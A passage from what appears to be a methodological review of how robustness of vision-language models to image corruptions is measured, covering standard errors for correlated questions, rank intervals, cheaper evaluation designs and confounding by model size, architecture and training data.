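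Many corruptions are close to this case. Even at high severity, 25% of the drops on MMBench and 50% of those on MMMU-Pro are at most one point. Chance would produce the observed violation rates of 30.2% and 56.1% if 36% of the sequences on MMBench and 67% of those on MMMU-Pro were flat and the rest rose steadily. The average rank correlations between severity level and drop would then be 0.64 and 0.33, close to the observed 0.71 and 0.34. Real sequences do not divide neatly into flat and steadily rising ones, but the violation rates alone are not evidence that severity fails to predict harm.

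Under glass blur, by contrast, Gemma 3's loss on MMBench falls from 10.7 points at the low level to 5.5 at the high level. The standard error of this difference is no more than about 2 points if high blur changes no more answers than low blur does. Among 378 sequences, one difference that large could still arise by chance. But from low to mid, the loss shrinks for eight of the nine models on MMBench and for all nine on MMMU-Pro, where the average loss falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points. Because the two question sets are separate, chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. The reversal is real, although the levels may be mislabelled, as discussed earlier.

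Solarizing, which inverts the brighter pixels, also counts as a violation in the family averages because its harm shrinks from the low to the mid level, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-VL and 0.2 for InternVL3.5. Its harm then grows by 4 and 6 points, respectively, at the high level. Chance could easily explain the small decreases from low to mid.

Saxena and colleagues claim that the violations are not sampling variance. This holds for accuracy on the benchmark itself, since rerunning the same questions should produce the same reversals. For similar questions in general, the claim holds for glass blur but has no support for most small reversals. A direct test would randomly shuffle each question's three answers among the levels many times and count the violations after each shuffle.

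### The worst of 133 settings

The worst measured drop across many settings usually overstates the true worst drop. If all 133 settings were harmless and each drop had an independent error of 0.8 points, the worst measured drop would still average about 2 points. The actual overestimate is smaller because the settings share questions and a clean score, but it grows with the number of settings. This makes worst-case drops hard to compare between campaigns of different sizes.

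Choosing a model's worst setting and measuring its drop on the same questions can overstate the drop. This bias is minor on MMBench, where strong upsampling is the worst setting for all nine models and lowers each model's score by at least 26 points. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B loses 7.4 points under both strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion, and 6.5 under strong zoom blur. Because the sampling errors are above one point, luck may decide which of these settings is worst and probably inflates the published drop. Evaluators can avoid this bias by finding the worst setting on half the questions and measuring its drop on the other half.

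### One question in 133 versions

Each model answers 869 MMBench questions in 133 corrupted versions, or 115,577 in total. Treating these as independent would give a standard error of about 0.1 points for the average corrupted accuracy, which is far too small. If a model can't read a small label on the clean image, it will probably fail on most corrupted copies too. For $m$ versions whose results correlate at $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent questions is

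$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.75$, 133 versions are worth 1.3 independent questions, and the standard error is about 1.0 points, ten times the naive figure.

Groups of related questions cause the same problem in language benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which contains the same questions in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

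Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, studied a close parallel to image corruption, in which 15 language models answered exam questions in 57 subjects, with each question presented in 100 differently worded prompts. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as the sample, several models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three could have ranked fourth. The second analysis used the same data but allowed for uncertainty from the choice of subjects.

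The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling whole questions:

1. Draw 869 questions at random from the 869, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, keep all its answers from every model, on the clean image, without the image and in every setting.
3. Recalculate every score and the ranking.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results for each score as its interval.

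Where several questions share an image, evaluators should draw images rather than individual questions, and in GRAPE-Bench they should draw videos. The procedure also works for scores without a simple error formula, such as the relative corruption error, whose denominator is uncertain. However, it treats the corruptions as fixed, so the intervals do not include the variation that would come from using other corruptions or seeds.

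### Ranks as intervals

Ranking 40 models involves 780 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 39 pairs would still differ significantly in tests at the 5% level. Likewise, a table of nine models in 133 settings contains 1,197 drops, of which about 60 would look significant at that level even if no corruption had any effect.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's correction offers the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but all three are under Holm's. Both can be too cautious when the results are strongly correlated, as they are when every model answers the same questions. *How to Run Statistics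 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, an open-source toolkit that widens the intervals for all pairs together and marks statistical ties as "rank bands".

Neuhof and Benjamini turn the corrected tests into an interval for each model's rank. With 1 as the best rank among $N$ models, the interval for a model runs from

$$1+\#\{\text{models significantly better}\}\quad\text{to}\quad N-\#\{\text{models significantly worse}\}.$$

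In the invented example below, every difference between two models has a standard error of 1.2 points. After a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, a difference must exceed about 3.4 points to be statistically significant.

| Model | Accuracy | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | none | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 78.5 | none | D, E | 1–3 |
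| C | 76.0 | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 75.0 | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 70.0 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

Tiers are easier to read than intervals but can mislead. When model A can't be separated from B, nor B from C, but A is clearly better than C, any grouping into tiers either splits a tied pair or puts A and C together. Intervals avoid this problem. With very many questions, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a difference exceeds a margin set in advance, such as two points.

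Some recent evaluations already follow these practices. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on 100 tasks with five runs each, reports the error from the choice of tasks separately from the variation between runs, and bases ranking claims on paired tests with Holm's correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyzes all the language models together in one statistical model that treats the questions as a random sample. NIST demonstrates a related family, generalized linear mixed models, which also estimate each question's difficulty. They can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

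NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers language model benchmarks, also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralizing from scores, according to the trade news site Executive Gov. NIST sought comments on the draft until March 31, 2026.

### What a large campaign costs

An evaluation with 40 models, 1,000 questions and 100 corruption settings needs 4 million answers, plus 80,000 for the clean and no-image runs. At one second per answer, that takes 47 days of continuous computing, and repeating everything with three prompts or three seeds would triple the time.

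The most direct way to reduce running time is to ask fewer questions. The reduced set of MLLM-IC keeps 8.4% of the questions, which cut the running time from 75 hours to 6.3 for DeepSeek-VL and from 60.7 to 5.1 for LLaVA. Qiu and colleagues report that the overall robustness trend stays the same, but standard errors are about 3.5 times as large on the smaller set. A capability score of 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points, compared with about 2 on the full set. Even the overall scores have standard errors of up to 1.2 points, so LLaVA-1.5's half-point lead over GPT-4o is no evidence that it is better.

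Choosing the questions carefully can reduce this loss. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. They model the probability that language model $l$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l+\beta_i)},$$

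where $\theta_l$ describes the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ the abilities that the question requires and $\beta_i$ roughly its difficulty. They first estimate the question values from earlier models' complete results. A new model then answers about 100 selected questions, which gives an estimate of $\theta_l$, and the formula predicts its answers to the rest. On an exam benchmark of 14,000 questions, the estimated scores were within about 2 points of the true ones on average.

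That precision is enough to compare models at 60% and 80% but not to detect drops of one or two points. The errors on clean and corrupted images would partly cancel, but the amount has to be measured. The method also needs complete results from earlier models, and correctness patterns can change as new kinds of model appear. *Scales++* (2025) gives the total number of calls for $m$ models as $km+\ell N$, where each model answers $k$ of $N$ items and choosing them takes $\ell$ calls per item. If ten models first run a full grid of 100,000 question-setting pairs and 40 models then answer a tenth of it, the total is 1.4 million calls, about a third of the full campaign.

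*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Kang and Lee, 2026) cut 43 VLM benchmarks from 386,324 questions to 9,377. The ranking of 30 models on the small set had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranking on the full set (after removal of uninformative questions), but the correlation was only 0.89 for models not used to select the questions. Several ways of choosing questions performed almost equally well. At 5% of the questions, the average correlation on unseen models was 0.925 for the paper's own method, 0.920 for a method based on representative "anchor" questions, and 0.909 for item response theory.

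These figures are for ordinary rankings, not rankings by accuracy drop. The methods behind them also remove every question that all models answer correctly, which would harm a corruption benchmark because accuracy on those questions can fall the most when the image is blurred. Selecting questions that respond to corruption, as Bench-C does, keeps them but overstates the average drop. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) is a more suitable starting point, because it separates what a question requires from the image, from the text and from both together.

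### Fewer questions, fewer settings or random settings

A campaign can also run fewer evaluations by leaving out settings or by testing each question under only a few randomly chosen settings. *ChEF* goes furthest, applying one random mixture of corruptions to each sample. The table compares designs that apply one corruption at a time. Its figures are based on 6% of answers changing in each setting, a correlation of 0.3 between a question's drops in different settings, and a clean run in every design. Errors are in percentage points.

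| Design, per model | Corrupted answers | Error of one setting's drop | Error of the mean drop | What it cannot estimate well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions in all 100 settings | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| 100 questions in all 100 settings | 10,000 | 2.4 | 1.4 | narrow task categories |
| 1,000 questions in the same 10 settings | 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.5, for those 10 only | the other 90 settings |
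| 1,000 questions, each in 10 random settings | 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.5 | whether a question survives every setting |
| 1,000 questions, each in 1 random setting | 1,000 | 7.7 | 0.8 | any single setting |

Cutting the number of questions by 90% more than triples the error in the mean drop. Testing each question in its own random tenth of the settings saves just as many answers but hardly changes the error, because extra versions of the same question add little information. Testing 1,000 questions in one random setting each takes a tenth as many answers as testing 100 questions in all 100 settings, and still estimates the mean drop more accurately.

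For ranking models by average robustness, the best use of a small budget is to assign corruption settings to questions at random, provided that every model gets the same pairs of questions and settings. This design is poor for finding which corruption hurts a model most. A benchmark designer who needs both results can run a few important settings on every question and assign the rest at random. Testing each question at every severity level of its assigned corruptions keeps the set of questions the same along each severity curve.

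## Separating robustness from model size and architecture

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than size, partly because the correlation between the number of parameters and F1 is only 0.05 across the 45 models in MVTamperBench. Recalculating the correlation from their published scores gives the same value, but this correlation is weak evidence that size has no effect.

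### What a correlation of 0.05 can rule out

For a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent models, the usual 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With $r=0.05$ and $n=45$, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between model size and robustness runs from −0.25 to 0.34. The data are therefore consistent with either a moderate benefit from size or a small disadvantage. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 independent models.

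These 45 models are not independent. Thirteen belong to the InternVL family, and seven are versions of LLaVA-OneVision or LLaVA-Video, which share much of their design. Counting each of the roughly 15 families as one observation would widen the interval to between −0.47 and 0.55. That assumption is extreme, but the families clearly affect the correlation. Leaving out the seven LLaVA models, which all score below 0.08, raises it to 0.26.

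The correlation also depends on the scale used for model size. With raw parameter counts, the seven models with 72 or 90 billion parameters strongly influence it. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 billion counts as much as going from 10 to 100 billion, the correlation is about 0.2, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues also sort the models into three size groups and report that larger models generally score higher. In their full results, the group means are 0.41 for small models, 0.50 for medium ones and 0.62 for large ones. But they define "large" as more than 26 billion parameters and count three 26B models as large. Moving those three to the medium group gives the medium and large groups the same mean, 0.55.

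### Trends within families

Comparing models within a family removes many of the differences between developers. The table gives F1 for seven families, with size in billions of parameters.

| Family | F1 at each size |
|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 1B: 0.072, 8B: 0.721, 26B: 0.873, 40B: 0.866 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2B: 0.513, 4B: 0.860, 8B: 0.875, 26B: 0.858, 38B: 0.873 |
| VILA1.5 | 3B: 0.508, 8B: 0.002, 13B: 0.391, 40B: 0.879 |
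| Qwen2-VL | 2B: 0.599, 7B: 0.009, 72B: 0.352 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11B: 0.847, 90B: 0.853 |
| Molmo | 1B: 0.842, 7B: 0.833 and 0.667, 72B: 0.667 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B: 0.001, 7B: 0.020, 72B: 0.045 |

InternVL2.5-8B scores 0.875 here but 0.721 in the paper's smaller tests of prompts and durations. The lower figure matches the older InternVL2-8B's score, so the model name in those tests is probably wrong.

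Qwen2-VL improves from 7B to 72B, but its 2B model beats both, which only partly supports Agarwal and colleagues' claim that it gains from size. VILA's 13B model scores below its 3B model, although they say that VILA improves consistently apart from its 8B version. Llama 3.2 hardly changes with size, and Molmo gets worse.

Some of these trends may reflect answering habits. Molmo-72B and one of the 7B Molmo models score 0.667 on every kind of tampering, the same score a model would get by always answering "yes". Qwen2-VL's drop in score from 2B to 7B could likewise reflect a switch from mostly answering "yes" to mostly answering "no". All these scores also come from a single prompt, and rewording it changed them greatly.

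### How pooling can hide an effect of size

A real benefit of model size can disappear when model families are pooled. In this invented example, each doubling of size adds 4 points to a robustness score in every family.

| Family | Sizes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1B, 2B, 4B | 70, 74, 78 |
| Q | 4B, 8B, 16B | 68, 72, 76 |
| R | 16B, 32B, 64B | 66, 70, 74 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size is exactly zero. Family R has the largest models but the weakest recipe, which cancels the benefit of size. At 16B, R scores 10 points lower than Q.

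A regression with family effects recovers the benefit. For model $i$ in family $f$, with robustness $R$ and size $S$,

$$R_{if}=\alpha_f+\beta\log_2 S_{if}+\varepsilon_{if}.$$

Each family has its own starting level $\alpha_f$, so only differences within families determine $\beta$, the gain per doubling. In the example, $\beta$ is 4. The standard error should be clustered by family to allow the unexplained parts $\varepsilon$ of related models to be correlated.

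MVTamperBench has 33 models in ten series with at least two sizes each, counting versions with extra tuning as separate series. Fitting this regression to them gives a gain of 0.13 in F1 per tenfold increase in size. With errors clustered by the six broader families, the 95% interval is about −0.14 to 0.39, but this range is rough because there are so few clusters. Without the InternVL models, the gain falls to 0.01. Size may therefore help InternVL, mainly among its smaller models, but there is little sign of a general effect in either direction.

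### Reporting clean accuracy beside size

Larger models are often more accurate on clean images too, so any comparison should report clean accuracy alongside model size. In VLM-RobustBench, InternVL3.5 has a clean accuracy on MMBench of 86.3%, 89.1% and 86.6% at 4B, 8B and 14B. The 14B model has the smallest average drop, but the 8B model is still the most accurate on corrupted images, at about 86% against 84%.

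Adding clean accuracy to the regression changes what the estimated effect of size means. Suppose each doubling of size adds 3 points to clean accuracy and 4 to corrupted accuracy, and that at a fixed size, corrupted accuracy rises point for point with clean accuracy. The estimated effect of a doubling is then 4 points without the adjustment and 1 point with it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs the 4-point estimate. The 1-point estimate measures how much size improves corrupted accuracy beyond the gain expected from higher clean accuracy.

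The adjusted figure can also mislead. If a larger model has the same clean accuracy as a smaller one, its training data or something else about it is probably worse. Comparing the two then mixes the benefit of size with the harm from that weakness. Reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates is safer than choosing one.

### What a parameter count leaves out

"Size" usually means the total number of parameters, most of which are in the language model, so a larger model may not have a larger vision encoder. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether VLMs can copy coloured grids into tables of numbers, lists the encoders of two model families. All InternVL3.5 models from 1B to 14B use the same type of encoder with 300 million parameters, and the 38B model uses one with 6 billion. Qwen3-VL uses a 300-million-parameter encoder at 4B and a 400-million-parameter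 one at 8B.

A small network trained to read a 48-by-48 grid from each Qwen encoder's output got 81.6% of the cells right with the smaller encoder and 72.3% with the larger one. Among the complete Qwen3-VL models, though, larger ones copied grids better. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B differ in at least two ways, the encoder and the language model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

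Mixture-of-experts models complicate the parameter count further because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL-30B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. MVTamperBench mixes the two ways of counting, listing MolmoE at 1B, roughly the number in use, and Aria at 25B, its total.

For VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues fitted a line within each model family to show how the mean accuracy drop changes with each tenfold increase in total parameters. A negative slope means larger models lose less accuracy. The drops below are calculated from their other scores.

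| Family and sizes | Mean drops, MMBench | Slope | Mean drops, MMMU-Pro | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL: 4B, 8B, 30B | 1.9, 2.5, 1.7 | −0.38 | −0.5, 0.5, 2.1 | +2.95 |
| InternVL3.5: 4B, 8B, 14B | 3.5, 3.3, 2.7 | −1.44 | 1.4, 2.3, 0.8 | −0.94 |
| Molmo2: 4B, 8B | 2.4, 2.1 | −1.00 | 0.6, 0.1 | −1.66 |

On MMBench, accuracy loss under corruption falls with model size in all three families, but each line is fitted to only two or three models. Molmo2's line fits perfectly because it has only two points, so the fit is not evidence of a trend. For Qwen3-VL, counting the 30B model as 3B reverses the sign of both slopes, to about +2.0 on MMBench and −2.3 on MMMU-Pro.

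For at least some corruptions, robustness differs more between model families than within them. Under strong pixelation, InternVL3.5 loses 13.0, 12.7 and 13.2 points on MMBench at its three sizes, while the Qwen3-VL models lose an average of 6.1. More than tripling the size of InternVL3.5 made no difference. The three InternVL3.5 models may lose similar amounts because they share an encoder, but they also share training data and image preprocessing.

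### Linking robustness to architecture

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that robust models tend to have deeper connections between vision and language and more training stages. They support this with a table of 11 model designs that lists each one's vision encoder, language model, method of connecting the two, and training stages.

The table can't support that conclusion. It has four designs in the high-scoring group, six in the middle and one, Phi, in the low group. LLaVA-OneVision, which accounts for five of the 13 low-scoring models, is missing. Aria is in the table's high group, although its score of 0.721 is classed as moderate in the full results. The listed features don't separate the groups well either. VILA and NVLM both use a 6-billion-parameter InternViT encoder, but the 40B VILA model scores 0.879 and NVLM about 0.56. Qwen2-VL and VILA both have three training stages, but one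 Qwen2-VL model scores almost zero.

With so few designs, some patterns will appear by chance. If half of all designs have a feature, all four high-scoring designs would share it by chance one time in 16. Someone who checks 16 such features should therefore expect to find one that all four share.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models that process images at several scales may cope better with blur than those with a fixed input size. It presents this as a hypothesis because the models it compares also differ in size and numerical precision.

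### The dispute over transformers and convolutional networks

Research on image classifiers faced the same problem when several studies reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that these studies often compared a convolutional network with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million, and that the two were often trained on different data with different methods.

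They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, which had almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet (76.9% and 76.8%). They then changed ResNet-50's training and components to see how much of the robustness gap would close. The first two rows of the table give accuracy under attack, and the last gives mCE, where lower is better.

| Test | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, best variant | DeiT-S |
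|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack on all pixels, after adversarial training | 32.3% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Adversarial patches | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

A smoother activation function eliminated the transformer's advantage on the first adversarial attack test, and stronger data augmentation reversed it on the second. On ImageNet-C, the transformer still led by 4.3 points.

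Bai and colleagues' best training recipe removed 5.6 points of the original 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C, yet they conclude that the training recipe is not the key to the difference. They also chose that recipe by trying several on the test sets. Their distillation results are better evidence for the role of architecture. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S still had an mCE of 54.2, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 reached 49.3.

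Their experiments also show that an identical training recipe is not always fair. When they trained ResNet-50 with the transformer's full recipe, its mCE improved only to 55.6, because the transformer's optimizer suited it poorly. A fair comparison needs a good recipe for each architecture, with similar effort spent finding each one.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later attributed transformers' robustness to several parts of their design other than self-attention, the mechanism that Bai and colleagues had considered essential. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found that newer convolutional networks could match or beat the best transformers, with no clear winner overall.

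### Swapping one component at a time

The most direct way to isolate the effect of one VLM component is to train several models that differ only in that component. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) first reproduced LLaVA-1.5 to check its training code, then changed one part of that recipe at a time, keeping the data, the random starting values and the order of training examples fixed.

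Karamcheti and colleagues compared four vision encoders of similar size in one experiment. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images to text, gave clearly better VLMs than DINOv2, which learns from images alone, or a standard ImageNet classifier. But the encoders also differed in their training data. The researchers point out that CLIP and SigLIP were trained on internet images, such as sketches and diagrams, that were missing from the other encoders' data. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removes this difference by training CLIP and DINO encoders from scratch with the same architecture and the same 10 million images.

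A comparison can favour one side even when the rest of the training recipe is fixed. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares VLMs that have a vision encoder with VLMs that feed image patches straight into the language model. In one comparison, the models with an encoder lead by 4.8 points on average. Lowering the encoder's learning rate removes most or all of such leads, so a researcher who happened to choose a low rate would have concluded that the encoder hardly matters. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) keeps the language model and tuning data fixed, but before one of the comparisons it gives its own encoder extra alignment training to handle images at their original resolution. Such steps may be necessary, and they should be reported among the differences between the models.

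A factorial design tests two components together. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used six LLaVA models that combine two encoders with three language models. For encoder $e$ and language model $l$, the robustness of each combination is

$$R_{el}=\mu+a_e+b_l+(ab)_{el},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_e$ the effect of the encoder and $b_l$ that of the language model. The last term shows whether an encoder helps more with one language model than with another.

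Karamcheti and colleagues measured clean performance, and Tu and colleagues tested their six LLaVA models on generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Neither project applied the full design to common corruptions. But Karamcheti and colleagues released all their trained models, so anyone could run a corruption benchmark on them without training anything. We would learn more about encoders from this than from adding 20 unrelated models to a leaderboard.

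Measuring inside the model can also help locate a weakness. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) measures the effect of corruption at the encoder's output, after the connector and in the final answer. The final answers seemed the most robust, but only because visual information carried over poorly to them even from clean images. A small drop in final-answer performance therefore does not prove that the encoder is robust.

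### Matched checkpoints

Developers often release checkpoints of a model from before and after a stage of training. Comparing the two isolates the effect of that stage, because the architecture and earlier training are the same. In the 2026 workshop paper *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues used four such pairs to study alignment training, which makes models follow instructions and people's preferences. They divided the aligned model's errors on corrupted images by the base model's, so a value below 1 favours the aligned model.

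| Pair | Questions per dataset | Error ratio, average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-2B, with and without preference training | 50 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, with and without instruction tuning | 10 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B, with and without instruction and preference training | 10 | 0.90 |
| "Gemma-3-7B", with and without the same training | 10 | 1.19 |

Mireku and colleagues conclude that the effect of alignment varies between models, and call their results preliminary. With ten questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 16 points. The Gemma base models had no instruction tuning, so their scores are low partly because they failed to answer in the required form. The last pair is also puzzling, because Google released Gemma 3 in 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B sizes, but not 7B.

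Like mCE, the ratio also counts errors that a model makes on clean images. On the object questions in GQA, the tuned Qwen model answered 80% of clean questions correctly and the base model 30%. The tuned model made 29% as many errors as the base model on clean images and 54% as many on corrupted ones. The paper counts this as an improvement in robustness, although the tuned model's advantage shrank under corruption. With 11 corruptions instead of four, the ratio for the same pair and dataset rises from 0.54 to 6.96. The paper attributes this to the base model's near-zero accuracy, but that would make the base model's errors large and the ratio small.

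MVTamperBench contains a larger test of this kind, which the paper doesn't discuss. It includes InternVL2.5 with and without preference training at four sizes, and the F1 scores at each size differ by at most 0.016 (0.513 and 0.529 at 2B, 0.875 and 0.864 at 8B). For this family and task, preference training hardly matters. The comparison also has the advantage of using the same videos and prompt for every model.

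### Testing the patch explanation

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and similar corruptions do so much harm because they disturb pixels within the encoder's patches, and other researchers have tested parts of this explanation.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PPOM* that the predictions of CLIP-based classifiers depend on how an image lines up with the patch grid, and improved these predictions by averaging them over slightly shifted copies of the image. In the coloured-grid test, Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of cells, keeping the image at 512 by 512 pixels and the patches at 16 by 16. Cells inside one patch were easier to recover from the encoder's output than cells split between patches. Accuracy peaked at 32 by 32 cells, where each cell fills exactly one patch.

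The same experiment suggests patches are only part of the problem. The small network recovered every cell of a 32-by-32 grid from the encoder outputs of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The complete Qwen model got only 35% of cells right on a 12-by-12 grid, about the same as guessing among three colours. Much of the loss must happen after the encoder, although the small network had the benefit of training on the task.

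Results from corruption tests are mixed. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller patches and higher resolution sometimes improve robustness, but the effect varies by field of use. Strong shot noise lowers the MMBench scores of the Gemma and InternVL models by more than 12 points, although under the patch explanation noise should do little harm because it leaves the arrangement of pixels intact.

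None of these experiments changes the patch grid while applying the most damaging corruptions. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes shifting images sideways in steps of 4 pixels, up to 16, which is a useful starting point. For an encoder with 16-pixel patches and no resizing, a 16-pixel shift moves the image by exactly one patch, while an 8-pixel shift splits every patch in half. If misaligned patches cause the damage, the 8-pixel shift should do more harm. A similar test would compare two versions of glass blur that swap pixels over the same distance, one only within patches and the other across their borders. If both lower accuracy equally, the patch borders are not what makes glass blur harmful.

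## Separating robustness from training data

Two models with the same size and architecture may have been trained on different data. Training data can improve a corruption score if it includes images with the same corruption, if it includes the benchmark's own questions, or if the developer used it to prepare the model for this kind of test. A model trained on millions of blurred photographs may handle blur well in use, but its score on blurred images is weak evidence that it would handle corruptions absent from its training data.

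### Corruptions already in the training data

When ImageNet-C appeared, most classifiers were trained only on ImageNet, so noise and blur were unfamiliar to them. Current vision encoders are trained on hundreds of millions of web images. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. A model trained on such images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions in training.

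LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial ones that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other photographs. To check this, the researchers used features from a CLIP encoder to measure the distance between each benchmark's images and LAION's. It was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. But a very strong version of a familiar corruption would also be far from ordinary web images, so the measure doesn't separate unfamiliarity from strength. Mosaics and glitch art are also established image styles, and a large web collection probably contains some.

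Li and colleagues also report that LAION-C separates models better. Across nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a larger version of the collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with an average of about 10% on other robustness sets. These figures cover all intensity levels, so much of the spread probably comes from differences between levels rather than between models. One LAION-trained model's accuracy on mosaics falls from 89.0% at the mildest level to 14.7% at the strongest. The 16 vision models in the paper's main table range from weak older classifiers to the best available, yet their average scores have a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

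The rankings are better evidence that LAION-C adds information. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models changes order.

The table gives percent accuracy for some of the systems, as of June 2025. Newer models have since replaced both VLMs.

| System | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Light and dark checkerboard | Pasted patches |
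|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, best of the 58 vision models | 67.5 | 48.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 23.4 | 7.0 |

The VLMs' ranking below EVA-G is hard to interpret. LAION-C's images come from ImageNet's validation set, and the vision models had trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while the VLMs had only a prompt describing the 16 classes. The paper also doesn't report the two VLMs' accuracy on undistorted images, so readers can't calculate how much the distortions reduced it.

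*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tests models trained on computer-generated images instead of photographs. Under shot noise, a standard ResNet-50 keeps 70% of its clean accuracy, while a version trained on generated images keeps 12%. For CLIP, the figures are 65% and 36%. The paper's explanation is that real photographs already contain such corruptions and generated images do not. The results fit this explanation, but generated images differ from photographs in other ways, and the models trained on them were also much less accurate on clean images.

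### Realistic or unfamiliar corruptions

Even if familiar corruptions no longer test generalization, one reason to keep them in a benchmark is that they resemble what cameras produce. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the street photographs in Cityscapes. Their average performance under artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad weather and at night. Some of that agreement may come from better models scoring higher on everything. The result also concerns models that share the same training data, whereas VLMs are trained on different data.

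Unfamiliar corruptions instead test how models handle kinds of damage that nobody planned for. A high score on them does not predict much about performance on phone photos, because phone cameras don't produce corruptions such as mosaics. A suite can include both kinds and report them separately, as in this invented example of accuracy drops in points.

| | Realistic corruptions | Unfamiliar corruptions | Average |
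|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 19 | 11 |
| Model Y | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Model Y wins on the average, but model X is the better choice for the phone.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on altered data as well. *Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, is accuracy on altered data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data predicts. The prediction comes from a line fitted to many baseline models. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, the line predicts

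$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where expit is the inverse of logit, and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which makes the relation between the two accuracies close to straight. Effective robustness is then

$$\rho=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}-\beta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

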